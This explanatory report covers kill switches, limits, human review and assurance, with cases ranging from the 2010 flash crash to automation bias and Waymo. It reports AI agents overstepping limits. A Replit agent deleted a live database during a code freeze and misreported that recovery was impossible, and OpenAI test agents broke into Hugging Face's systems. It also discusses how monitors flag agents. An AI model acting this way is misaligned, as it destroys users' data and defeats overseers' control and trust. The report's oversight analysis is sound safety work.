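On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. The trouble came from how several programs reacted to one another, rather than from a single program broken in the way Knight's was.

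At 2:32 p.m., on a day when markets were already unsettled, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. An earlier sale of the same size by the company had taken more than five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

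High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, probably bought the first contracts. They prefer not to hold many, so they soon resold some. This raised the trading volume, and the fund's program reacted by selling faster, although other buyers had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes. Then the high-frequency traders began trading contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Over about the same period, the price fell by another 1.7%.

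At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The safeguard is meant to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a set level. According to IFM (2011), a report on the crash, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

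The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and roughly another 40,000 while the price was recovering, so its selling alone was not enough to keep the price falling. The high-frequency traders may not deserve all the blame either. *The Flash Crash*, a set of academic slides based on detailed trading records, concludes that they didn't cause the crash and traded that day as they had on the three days before.

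The disruption to many individual shares worsened after the pause. Trading firms had their own automatic stops, which halted their programs when prices moved too far. Staff then had to check whether the prices were real and whether it was safe to continue. Some firms returned to manual trading and couldn't keep up, and a significant number withdrew altogether. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

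Each firm's stop was sensible on its own, but when many firms stopped at once, they withdrew their offers to buy while other people's orders to sell kept arriving. The exchange's pause, by contrast, stopped buyers and sellers together. Simultaneous stops could cause the same problem in payments if several banks switched off their models on the same signal and all sent their customers to one backup service.

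### Rules for pauses, limits and kill switches

After the crash, the SEC introduced trading pauses, also called circuit breakers, for all shares in the S&P 500, according to a newspaper report quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). A pause stops all trading in a share after a large price move.

In November 2010, the SEC also adopted its market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. The checks must block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look mistaken, such as duplicates or orders with the wrong price or size. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

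The rule was in force when Knight's program failed. Knight's staff had assessed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They had not considered what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks used test data in the live market, and it had fixed only that problem. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

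A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and prevents it from sending new ones. After the Knight case, the law firm WilmerHale advised brokers, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function. A person can operate a kill switch, but at Knight's rate of trading, each minute of delay would have allowed nearly 90,000 more trades.

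The recovery on 6 May is not conclusive evidence that trading pauses help. The regulators' report says that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five-second pause, but nobody can know what the price would have done without it. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets, but it owns the exchange and so was not a neutral judge of the safeguard. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of the regulators' advisory committee agreed that the pause had worked well that day but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

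A pause can also make matters worse. If traders expect the market to close soon, they have a reason to sell first, which pushes the price towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% move in a main share index and a closure for the rest of the day after a 7% move. On 7 January, the index fell far enough to close the market within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. The rule may not have caused the fall, since investors were already worried about China's economy. But the 5% and 7% limits were close together, and everyone could see the index approaching them. The Chicago pause would have been much harder to anticipate because it depended on other people's stop-loss orders.

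The magnet effect requires people who know the limit and gain by acting before it is reached. Most of the bank's customers have no reason to hurry a payment when the fraud model may soon stop, but a thief who knows about the stop does.

### AI agents in 2025 and 2026

An AI agent can do serious damage with a single action, in which case stopping it afterwards is too late. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, an AI coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live company database on 18 July 2025 during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since nothing prevented the agent from deleting the data.

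Fortune (2025) reports that the user, Jason Lemkin, recovered the data manually, although the agent had told him that restoring an earlier version would not work. If he had trusted the agent, the loss could have been permanent. Replit's chief executive said that the company had introduced automatic separation of development and live databases, a better way to restore earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases protects the live data even if the agent ignores an instruction. PocketOS lost its database nine months later on a different provider's systems, so Replit's fix had not spread to the rest of the industry.

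In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These are the main dates from the technical report OpenAI published that August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes an affected internal service offline. |
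| 7 July | The tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible. |

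OpenAI took nine days from the start of the main intrusion to connect it with its own agents. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report, gives about ten. Hugging Face stopped the attack sooner, two days after detecting it, according to the same article. It could close off access, rebuild the affected machines and replace stolen credentials without knowing who was responsible. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it still didn't know which model had powered the agents.

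But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model were still gaining unauthorised access inside OpenAI, using material left over from the earlier activity. Only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source, and it didn't know it had to until 20 July.

Slow detection was only part of the problem. Staff investigated the 27 June alert, two weeks before the main intrusion, and let the test continue. They knew less then than OpenAI knows now, though OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. An automatic stop would have halted the test without leaving the decision to staff, but it would also have interrupted every test that set off a similar alert for a harmless reason.

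OpenAI later ran the automatic review system from its public products on some of the agents' records, and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The system had been off during the test so that OpenAI could measure its models' full abilities. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI did the check itself, on an incident it already understood. One would also need to know how often the system flags harmless work to judge whether it could stop agents automatically. Hugging Face made a smaller change, ensuring that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. This matters because the intruders had spread through its systems over a weekend.

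### Limits that work before anyone detects a fault

A rate limit restricts how many actions of one kind a system can take in a given time. Without one, a thief who finds a kind of payment that the bank's model always approves can repeat it a thousand times in an afternoon. If the bank releases no more than one large transfer a day to any new recipient, the thief needs a thousand recipient accounts to do the same damage in a day. The limit works even before the bank notices the fraud.

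A spending cap stops losses at a known total, whereas under a rate limit they keep growing, though more slowly, until someone intervenes. For example, a company could give an AI agent a £500 budget for cloud services, so that an agent stuck in a loop overnight can't spend more than that.

Designers have to choose carefully what a limit counts. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database did so with one action, so a limit on the amount of data deleted would have saved it, but a limit of ten actions a minute would not have. When many agents act together, their owners also need a limit for the whole group. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. If each could take ten actions a minute, together they could take 7,000.

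Making actions reversible reduces the harm in a different way. The exchanges could cancel most of the absurd trades of 6 May 2010. A database can hide deleted records for a week before erasing them, but this works only if the agent can't shorten the week or erase the hidden records itself. The backup also has to cover everything the agent can change. According to The Stack, Replit's restore function covers edits, database changes and the agent's conversation history, but it can't take back an e-mail or a payment.

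For actions that nobody can undo, the bank can add a delay. Suppose that it holds each transfer for a fixed time before sending the money, and cancels all waiting transfers when it stops the model. The harm is then:

wrong decisions that take effect = decision rate × share wrong × (total time to stop − delay)

If the delay is at least as long as the total time to stop, no mistakes take effect. For example, with five mistakes a second and ten minutes to a stop, a five-minute delay halves the number that take effect, from 3,000 to 1,500, and a ten-minute delay prevents them all. A delay helps only if something reveals the fault before the delay ends. If the bank learns of a fraud from a customer three weeks later, a ten-minute delay doesn't help, and customers won't accept a three-week delay.

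A delay also gives up some of the speed that made automation attractive. The bank should therefore delay only the few transfers that can cause a serious loss, and let card payments in shops go through at once.

### The cost of stopping by mistake

A stop is expensive if nothing can take over the system's work. Suppose the bank refuses every payment while its model is off. If each wrongly refused payment costs £5, the faulty update that wrongly blocks 5% of payments costs £25 a second, while the stop costs about £500 a second. Over ten minutes, the fault would cost £15,000 and the stop about £300,000. For this fault, the bank would do better to leave the model running while it looked for the cause.

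If the model might release a fraudulent transfer of £1 million, preventing that loss is worth 200,000 refused payments, or about 33 minutes with the model off. So the bank needs a different threshold for each kind of failure. It could also stop only large transfers and let smaller ones continue.

A good fallback makes the decision much easier. If the bank can switch back to the previous version of the model within two seconds, a false alarm does little harm, so the stop can be far more sensitive. But engineers have to test the switch in advance. When Knight's technicians went back to an earlier version, they spread the fault to seven more servers.

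False stops become more frequent as engineers add signals. The bank could easily tolerate one signal that misfires once a year, but a hundred independent signals like it would stop the model about twice a week. The bank could require two signals to agree, but it would then detect some faults later. An attacker who knows the rule could trigger a stop, for instance by flooding the bank with obviously fraudulent payments.

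Some losses are harder to measure in pounds. In its first statement on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) said it was introducing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". Staff who expect a stop to delay important work have a reason to wait for more evidence before ordering one. A company can reduce the pressure to wait by deciding beforehand which signals justify a stop, and by not blaming anyone who acts on a false alarm.

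## Human review and what it costs in speed

Referral means sending a decision to a person instead of letting the system act alone, for example when a model abstains or a guard holds a payment. The person may notice what the model missed, but works far more slowly. If each review takes two minutes, the bank would need 12,000 reviewers working at every moment to check every payment its model handles. It can therefore refer only a small share and has to choose which payments to send.

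### When a referral is worth its cost

The bank should refer a payment if the harm it expects a reviewer to prevent exceeds the cost of the review and the delay:

*p* × *r* × *H* > *c* + *d*

Here *p* is the probability that the model's decision is wrong, *r* is the chance that a reviewer would correct that mistake, and *H* is the harm the mistake would do. *c* is the cost of the reviewer's time, and *d* is the cost of making the customer wait.

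Suppose a review costs £1 in staff time and another £1 in delay, and reviewers correct 80% of the model's mistakes. If a wrongly refused card costs £5, a referral pays only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being wrong, and in that case the model should change its answer instead. For a transfer that could lose £1 million, a referral pays once the chance of a mistake exceeds one in 400,000.

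If the model referred 1% of all payments, reviewers would receive 3,600 an hour. At two minutes each, that would keep 120 people busy day and night, which would take about 580 employees. In the earlier example, the 1% of payments where the model was least confident contained 90% of its mistakes, or 778 a day. Reviewers would correct about 620 of these at a total cost of £172,800, or nearly £280 per mistake. That is worth paying to catch a large fraudulent transfer, but far too much to correct a refused card. If the model referred only large transfers, which make up one payment in 10,000, reviewers would receive 36 an hour, slightly more than one person could check.

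The amount of a transfer is also a safer reason to refer it to a human reviewer than the model's confidence, because the bank knows the amount exactly and the model's confidence can be misleading.

Reviewers also make new mistakes, which the formula leaves out. Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of referred payments, and reviewers overturn 2% of its correct decisions. Out of 10,000 referrals, they correct 80 of the 100 mistakes and wrongly overturn 198 correct decisions. The review is still worthwhile if the mistakes it corrects are much worse than the ones it adds, for example if an added mistake only delays an honest transfer for an hour.

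### Why queues grow

If payments create 120 reviewers' worth of work on average, a team of 120 is too small, and the queue tends to keep growing. Payments arrive irregularly, and reviewers can't use the time they lose in a quiet minute to catch up in a busy one.

For a single reviewer, if cases arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average wait before a review starts is:

average wait = average review time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

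where *u* is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With two-minute reviews, this gives the following waits.

| Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 8 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 3 hours 18 minutes |

A reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has only three free minutes an hour to work off a backlog. If every review took exactly two minutes, the waits would be half as long but would rise just as steeply.

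Large teams have shorter waits because the next case goes to whoever is free first. By the standard formula for a shared queue, if 125 reviewers had enough work for 120, payments would wait about 13 seconds on average. But such a team has almost no spare capacity. Suppose a new phone app produces payments that the model can't classify confidently, and referrals double to 7,200 an hour. The team can handle 3,750, so the backlog grows by 3,450 an hour, and a customer who joins the queue at the end of the first hour waits 55 minutes.

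A distribution shift can cause this kind of surge, so the reviewers may be most overloaded when the model is least reliable. A thief could also cause one by sending thousands of doubtful payments to hide a theft among them.

Managers can shorten the queue by telling reviewers to hurry. If reviewers spend one minute on each payment instead of two, they can check twice as many. But if they then catch 40% of the mistakes in the payments they check instead of 80%, they correct no more mistakes than before, even though they now review every payment.

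### Approval, veto and audit

A person can review a decision before it happens, while there is still time to stop it, or afterwards.

| Form of review | Time needed before the action takes effect | Mistakes it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A complete review | Any that the reviewer recognises |
| Supervision with a veto | Enough to notice, understand and object | Those that show some sign in time |
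| Audit afterwards | None | Later mistakes of the same kind |

Approval is the only one of the three that blocks an action when the reviewer does nothing. With a veto, the action goes ahead unless someone objects, so a distracted or overloaded supervisor lets everything through. A veto also requires a delay to give the supervisor time to object. Nobody can veto individual payments when a hundred new ones appear on the screen every second, though a person can still use a kill switch to stop the whole system.

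Audits don't slow decisions down, because people check them afterward. Four or five people could check a random sample of 1,000 payments a day. If a faulty update made 5% of decisions wrong, they would find about 50 mistakes in the first day's sample, but the model would have made 432,000 by the end of that day. If the fault affected one payment in a million, the sample would almost certainly contain none of its mistakes. So audits suit frequent mistakes that the bank can reverse, such as refused cards, but actions like the PocketOS deletion need approval beforehand.

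### Taking over from a car

Makers of partly automated cars rely on drivers to supervise the driving, and researchers have measured how quickly drivers take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It found the average take-over time of 2.72 seconds cited at the start. A car at 108 km/h travels 82 metres in that time.

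Drivers take some of that time by choice. They averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency, and the slowest group had a 60-second countdown. Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer than those who weren't, which adds 40 metres of travel at the same speed.

Drivers on real roads may well be slower than these figures suggest. Participants were a second faster the second time they had to take over, and a driver whose car has run without trouble for months has had no such practice. Only five of the studies used a real car. The measured time also ends when the driver first moves the wheel, brake or a button, and that movement may be the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier reviews that judged less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and ten seconds adequate. To give ten seconds' warning at 108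 km/h, the car would have to detect a situation it can't handle 300 metres ahead.

Better warnings shorten takeover time, though estimates of how much differ. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, found that alerts reduced takeover time by 65%. Zhang and colleagues pooled comparisons and found that an alert saved 0.58 seconds, about a fifth of the average takeover time.

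A driver who is watching the road can still react late. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers responded to hazards later and closer to a collision when they supervised an automated car than when they drove themselves.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes Volvo's test-track experiments, in which 106 people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed into the object while looking at it.

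Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers expected the car to deal with the object and didn't understand that they had to act. People may feel safer on a test track than on a road, and with only 76 drivers in the study, the true share of such drivers could plausibly be from 18% to 39%. Still, the result makes it hard to justify any design that treats a driver's open eyes as proof of supervision, because a camera that tracks where she is looking can't detect whether she intends to brake.

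### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, also affects experts who have plenty of time. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

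| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives *r* in the referral rule, the chance that a reviewer corrects a mistake the machine has made. It is far lower than the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right, so a bank that used its reviewers' general accuracy for *r* would badly overestimate how many mistakes they would correct. If *r* falls from 80% to 20%, a mistake has to be four times as likely before a referral is worthwhile.

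Even the most experienced radiologists changed a correct suggestion to a wrong grade 17.7% of the time (middle column). If they kept changing correct suggestions and fixing wrong ones at the same rates regardless of the AI's accuracy, their review would improve the results only when the AI was wrong on more than 28% of cases. With a more accurate AI, they would spoil more grades than they corrected. This calculation is crude because it treats a slightly wrong grade and a missed cancer as equally bad, which a hospital would not.

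*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the experiment didn't use a real AI system. The figures may not carry over to practice. Nearly one in three suggestions was wrong, and a hospital would be unlikely to buy a system with that error rate. The experiment also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so the table doesn't show how the radiologists would have graded the same images without any suggestions.

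*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* made that comparison with nine readers, who looked at brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without its help and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Experience protected readers completely here but only partly in the mammogram study, and three readers per group are too few to show why.

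Apart from automation bias, a reviewer may repeat a model's mistake because both see the same information. If a thief has talked a customer into making a transfer, the payment details look normal to both the model and the clerk. To catch the mistake, the clerk needs more information, for instance from phoning the customer, and getting it takes longer than two minutes.

### Code review under AI-generated volume

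Approval before action is already widespread at software companies. A programmer proposes a change, and a colleague reads it and comments on it or approves it before it enters the product. AI tools now write changes faster than people can read them.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written, and the number of changes had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

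| Share of changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The share of changes approved without any comment stayed at about half. Because the total number of changes had tripled, people still reviewed more than twice as many as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

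The company has so far seen no clear sign of harm. Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes after they went in, and AI-written changes were not unusually likely to need a quick repair. Perhaps many human reviews had never caught much. But the researchers warn that these measures miss many defects and long-term problems. Someone also has to notice a fault before anyone can undo the change, and fewer people were checking the changes. The study covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

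Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. In the survey, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since colleagues began writing code with AI, while 22% said it had become easier. Reviewers also reported changes in how they worked: 47% said they now more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often, and 42% said they felt pressure to hurry more often, while 13% said less often. One developer complained that code authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

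Developers often can't answer questions about code an AI tool wrote for them, so the reviewer may be the first person to think about it. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the normal way of viewing e-mail. The team realised this only after merging the change.

Using AI to review code didn't solve the problem of volume. Most respondents said it made their reviews better and faster, yet those who used it had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suspect that overload leads reviewers to turn to AI. The findings rest on people's own impressions, and only 9% of those invited answered. Respondents said one of the most helpful remedies was to move work back to the author, who can go through the change with an AI reviewer before asking a colleague to look at it.

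Reviewing hasn't declined equally everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor. The rate was lowest for accounts that submit very large numbers of changes, whether or not they use AI, falling from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. This pattern is better explained by changes arriving faster than people can review them than by reviewers trusting AI-written code more.

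### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose conventional software classifies what its radar detects. Operators see the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, reported by The Register (2004), the equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had failed. Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and they lacked communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace.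 The summary concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot who was returning to his aircraft carrier. In a third incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot bombed the radar without hurting anyone.

A report by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements in the campaign, a rate the Army found unacceptable. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the system appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, so the rate corresponds to two friendly targets out of eleven. This rate is a poor measure of how often Patriot misidentified aircraft, because nearly all the aircraft it detected were friendly and it fired on almost none of them.

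A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated the Patriot system from August 2003 to June 2004. It calculated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very small error rate could lead to friendly-fire deaths. It found three shortcomings, which were unreliable identification of friendly aircraft, poor sharing of information between units, and largely automatic operation. Operators had learned to trust the software, which suits defence against heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The task force recommended giving operators more control, with new displays, software and training to support it.

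In the Tornado case, a person had the final say and confirmed the machine's mistake. To correct it, the crew needed either more time or information from a source other than the screen, and they believed they had neither.

### What the US requires for autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version), requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

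US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, controls that trained operators can easily understand, and clear procedures for switching a system on and off. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. Senior officials must approve most weapons that select and attack targets on their own, both before formal development and again before deployment.

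Some defensive weapons don't need this senior approval, including operator-supervised systems that protect bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption makes sense because a ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to incoming missiles. But supervisors also have the least time in these attacks to notice that a target is friendly, so avoiding strikes on friendly targets has to depend mostly on testing and good identification equipment.

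### Is the person really deciding?

The best argument for human review is that people can use knowledge the system lacks. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. Nobody had given the software that reason for doubt. This one success can't show how often officers in his position would be right.

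Supporters also say that review keeps a person accountable, but accountability makes a system safer only if that person could have prevented the failure. Critics reply that the person may only be there to take the blame. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column reprinted in The Straits Times, describes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* finds that people blame drivers even for crashes the drivers couldn't reasonably have avoided.

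Spatola (2026) warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human oversight can become "procedural theater". He writes about US government offices, but the warning applies equally to companies and to laws that require human oversight, such as the EU's AI Act. In his research, tools that gave people direct answers were associated with growing reliance, and people then missed even obvious errors. Explanations help mainly when checking them takes less effort than doing the task unaided. He wants agencies to test whether officials can still spot a system's failures after long use.

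A bank could do this by adding known frauds to its reviewers' queue, as airport security services insert fake weapons into X-ray images. If reviewers catch 80 out of 100, the bank has a usable estimate of *r*. If they catch only 20, the review is mostly a formality. The test has to include frauds that the model wrongly approved in the past, because obvious ones would make the reviewers look better than they are.

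Review is most likely to work for decisions that are rare, high-stakes and able to wait, such as the bank's large transfers. Two reviewers sharing all 36 an hour would be busy 60% of the time, and a transfer would wait about a minute on average for review. The reviewers would also have time to phone some customers. Keeping two of them on duty around the clock takes about ten employees, who would cost little compared with a possible loss of £1 million.

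### When waiting is more dangerous

In some situations, the harm from delay, *d*, outweighs everything else in the referral rule. A crew under missile attack can't spend two minutes on each target. A fighter aircraft's ground-collision system can't get approval from an unconscious pilot. A car travelling at 54 km/h that detects a child in the road 30 metres ahead has two seconds before it hits her. That is less than the average takeover time, so the car should brake by itself, even though it will sometimes brake unnecessarily.

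People can also override a machine that is right. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. Conventional collision-avoidance software issued instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. An overworked air traffic controller, who couldn't see those instructions, told the first crew to descend too. They obeyed him, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the software if a controller contradicts it.

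The software had better information in this case because the two aircraft had exchanged data directly and coordinated their instructions. Its task was also narrow enough for engineers to specify and test. Fraud models and AI agents have much vaguer tasks, so their owners have less reason to let them make the final decision. But the owners still have to decide in advance what happens while a case waits for a person. Holding a suspicious transfer usually does little harm. If an intruder is copying a company's files, he can take more every minute the system waits for approval to disconnect him, so it is better to disconnect him first and let a person reverse the decision later.

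## Assurance from design through operation

The bank now has a model, a guard, an automatic stop and reviewers for its large transfers. Before relying on them, it needs evidence that they work together, and fresh evidence whenever one changes. It collects this evidence in stages, from the first design until it switches the system off.

| Stage | Evidence | Claim it supports | What it cannot show |
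|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | List of harmful failures, their causes and controls | The designers have planned for these failures | Whether the list is complete |
| Data and model tests | Checks of records and labels, error rates for each kind of payment | The model meets its target on cases like the test cases | How it handles new kinds of payment |
| Whole-system tests | Results with real software and staff, and with parts broken on purpose | The guard, the stop and the staff respond as planned | How often such faults occur in use |
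| Running alongside the old system | Decisions on live payments that have no effect | The model can handle today's mix of payments | How customers and criminals react to it |
| Limited release | Outcomes for a small share of payments | No common fault appears in real use | The rate of rare failures |
| Full use and monitoring | A growing record of failures and traffic | The failure rate so far is below some limit | Whether next month will be like the last |
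| Update | Comparison of the old and new versions | Common cases have not become worse | Whether the old record still applies in full |
| Retirement | Record of removed access and connections | Nothing can still trigger the old version | Whether its replacement is better |

### Before the system acts

Engineers often analyse hazards with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list the ways each part can fail, the effects of each failure, how people would notice it and what would limit the damage. Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI by looking for failures at four levels. If the bank had an agent that resent failed payments, a component failure might be misreading an account number, and a failure in the agent's working loop might be resending the same payment endlessly. A failure of conduct might be using a password without permission. At the network level, other banks' agents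 might respond by resending their own payments. Testers can use the list to decide what to test, but no test can show them how many hazards it omits.

In whole-system tests, engineers break things on purpose. They might disconnect the customer database, delay the guard's answer, or trigger an alert on a Sunday night to see who responds. If Knight Capital had tested its order program with a simulated runaway order, it would probably have found that its $2 million limit wasn't connected.

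The bank can then run the new model in shadow mode, where it records a decision on every live payment but only the old system's decision takes effect. If the two disagree on one payment in 1,000, there would be 8,640 disagreements a day. Checking them all at a minute each would take 144 hours, so the bank would check a sample. It would also have to sample the payments on which the two agree, because both may be wrong.

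Thirty days in shadow mode cover 259 million payments. Even if checkers could confirm that none of the decisions was a serious error, the result would only support an error rate below 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per decision, and that upper bound is about 36 times the bank's limit. Shadow mode also can't show what would have happened after a different decision. If the old system blocks a thief's payment, the bank can't see how the thief would have responded to the new system's decision. The problem is worse in a car, because once the shadow system would have braked and the driver didn't, the car is no longer where the system would have put it.

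### Limited release and monitoring

In a limited release, the new model decides a random 1% of payments, so customers' complaints can reveal a common fault while it still does little damage. But a model that makes one serious error a year on all the traffic would make one a century on 1% of it. For errors that rare, a limited release reduces the possible harm but gives very little evidence of how often they happen. It also works only if the new code runs, and Knight's did not run during its staged installation.

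After full release, the bank has to notice when performance gets worse. Suppose its daily audit normally finds five wrongly refused cards, and it wants to know soon if that number doubles. A rule that raises an alarm on any day with ten or more would give a false alarm about once a month. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, uses the days together:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's failures − 7.2)

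The 7.2 is the difference between the bad rate of 10 and the normal rate of 5, divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio. On normal days the total tends to fall back to zero. If the rate doubles to 10, the total rises by an average of 2.8 a day, so an alarm set at 14 would sound after about five days. A higher setting gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

Any such monitor needs data on how much work the system did as well as how often it failed. Pan and colleagues observe that AI incident records usually describe what went wrong without giving the number of tasks or hours, so nobody can calculate failure rates from them.

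### Waymo's record

The driverless taxi company Waymo has published more operating evidence than its competitors and has expanded in stages. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that its cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. According to Waymo, its total across five urban areas reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026. The total was about 96 million a year earlier, so nearly two-thirds of the miles come from a single year.

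Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash in which one of its cars was hit or hit something, regardless of fault. The table covers crashes with a reported injury.

| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing or turning at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
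| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% (69–91%) |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |
| Pedestrian hurt | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Cyclist hurt | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
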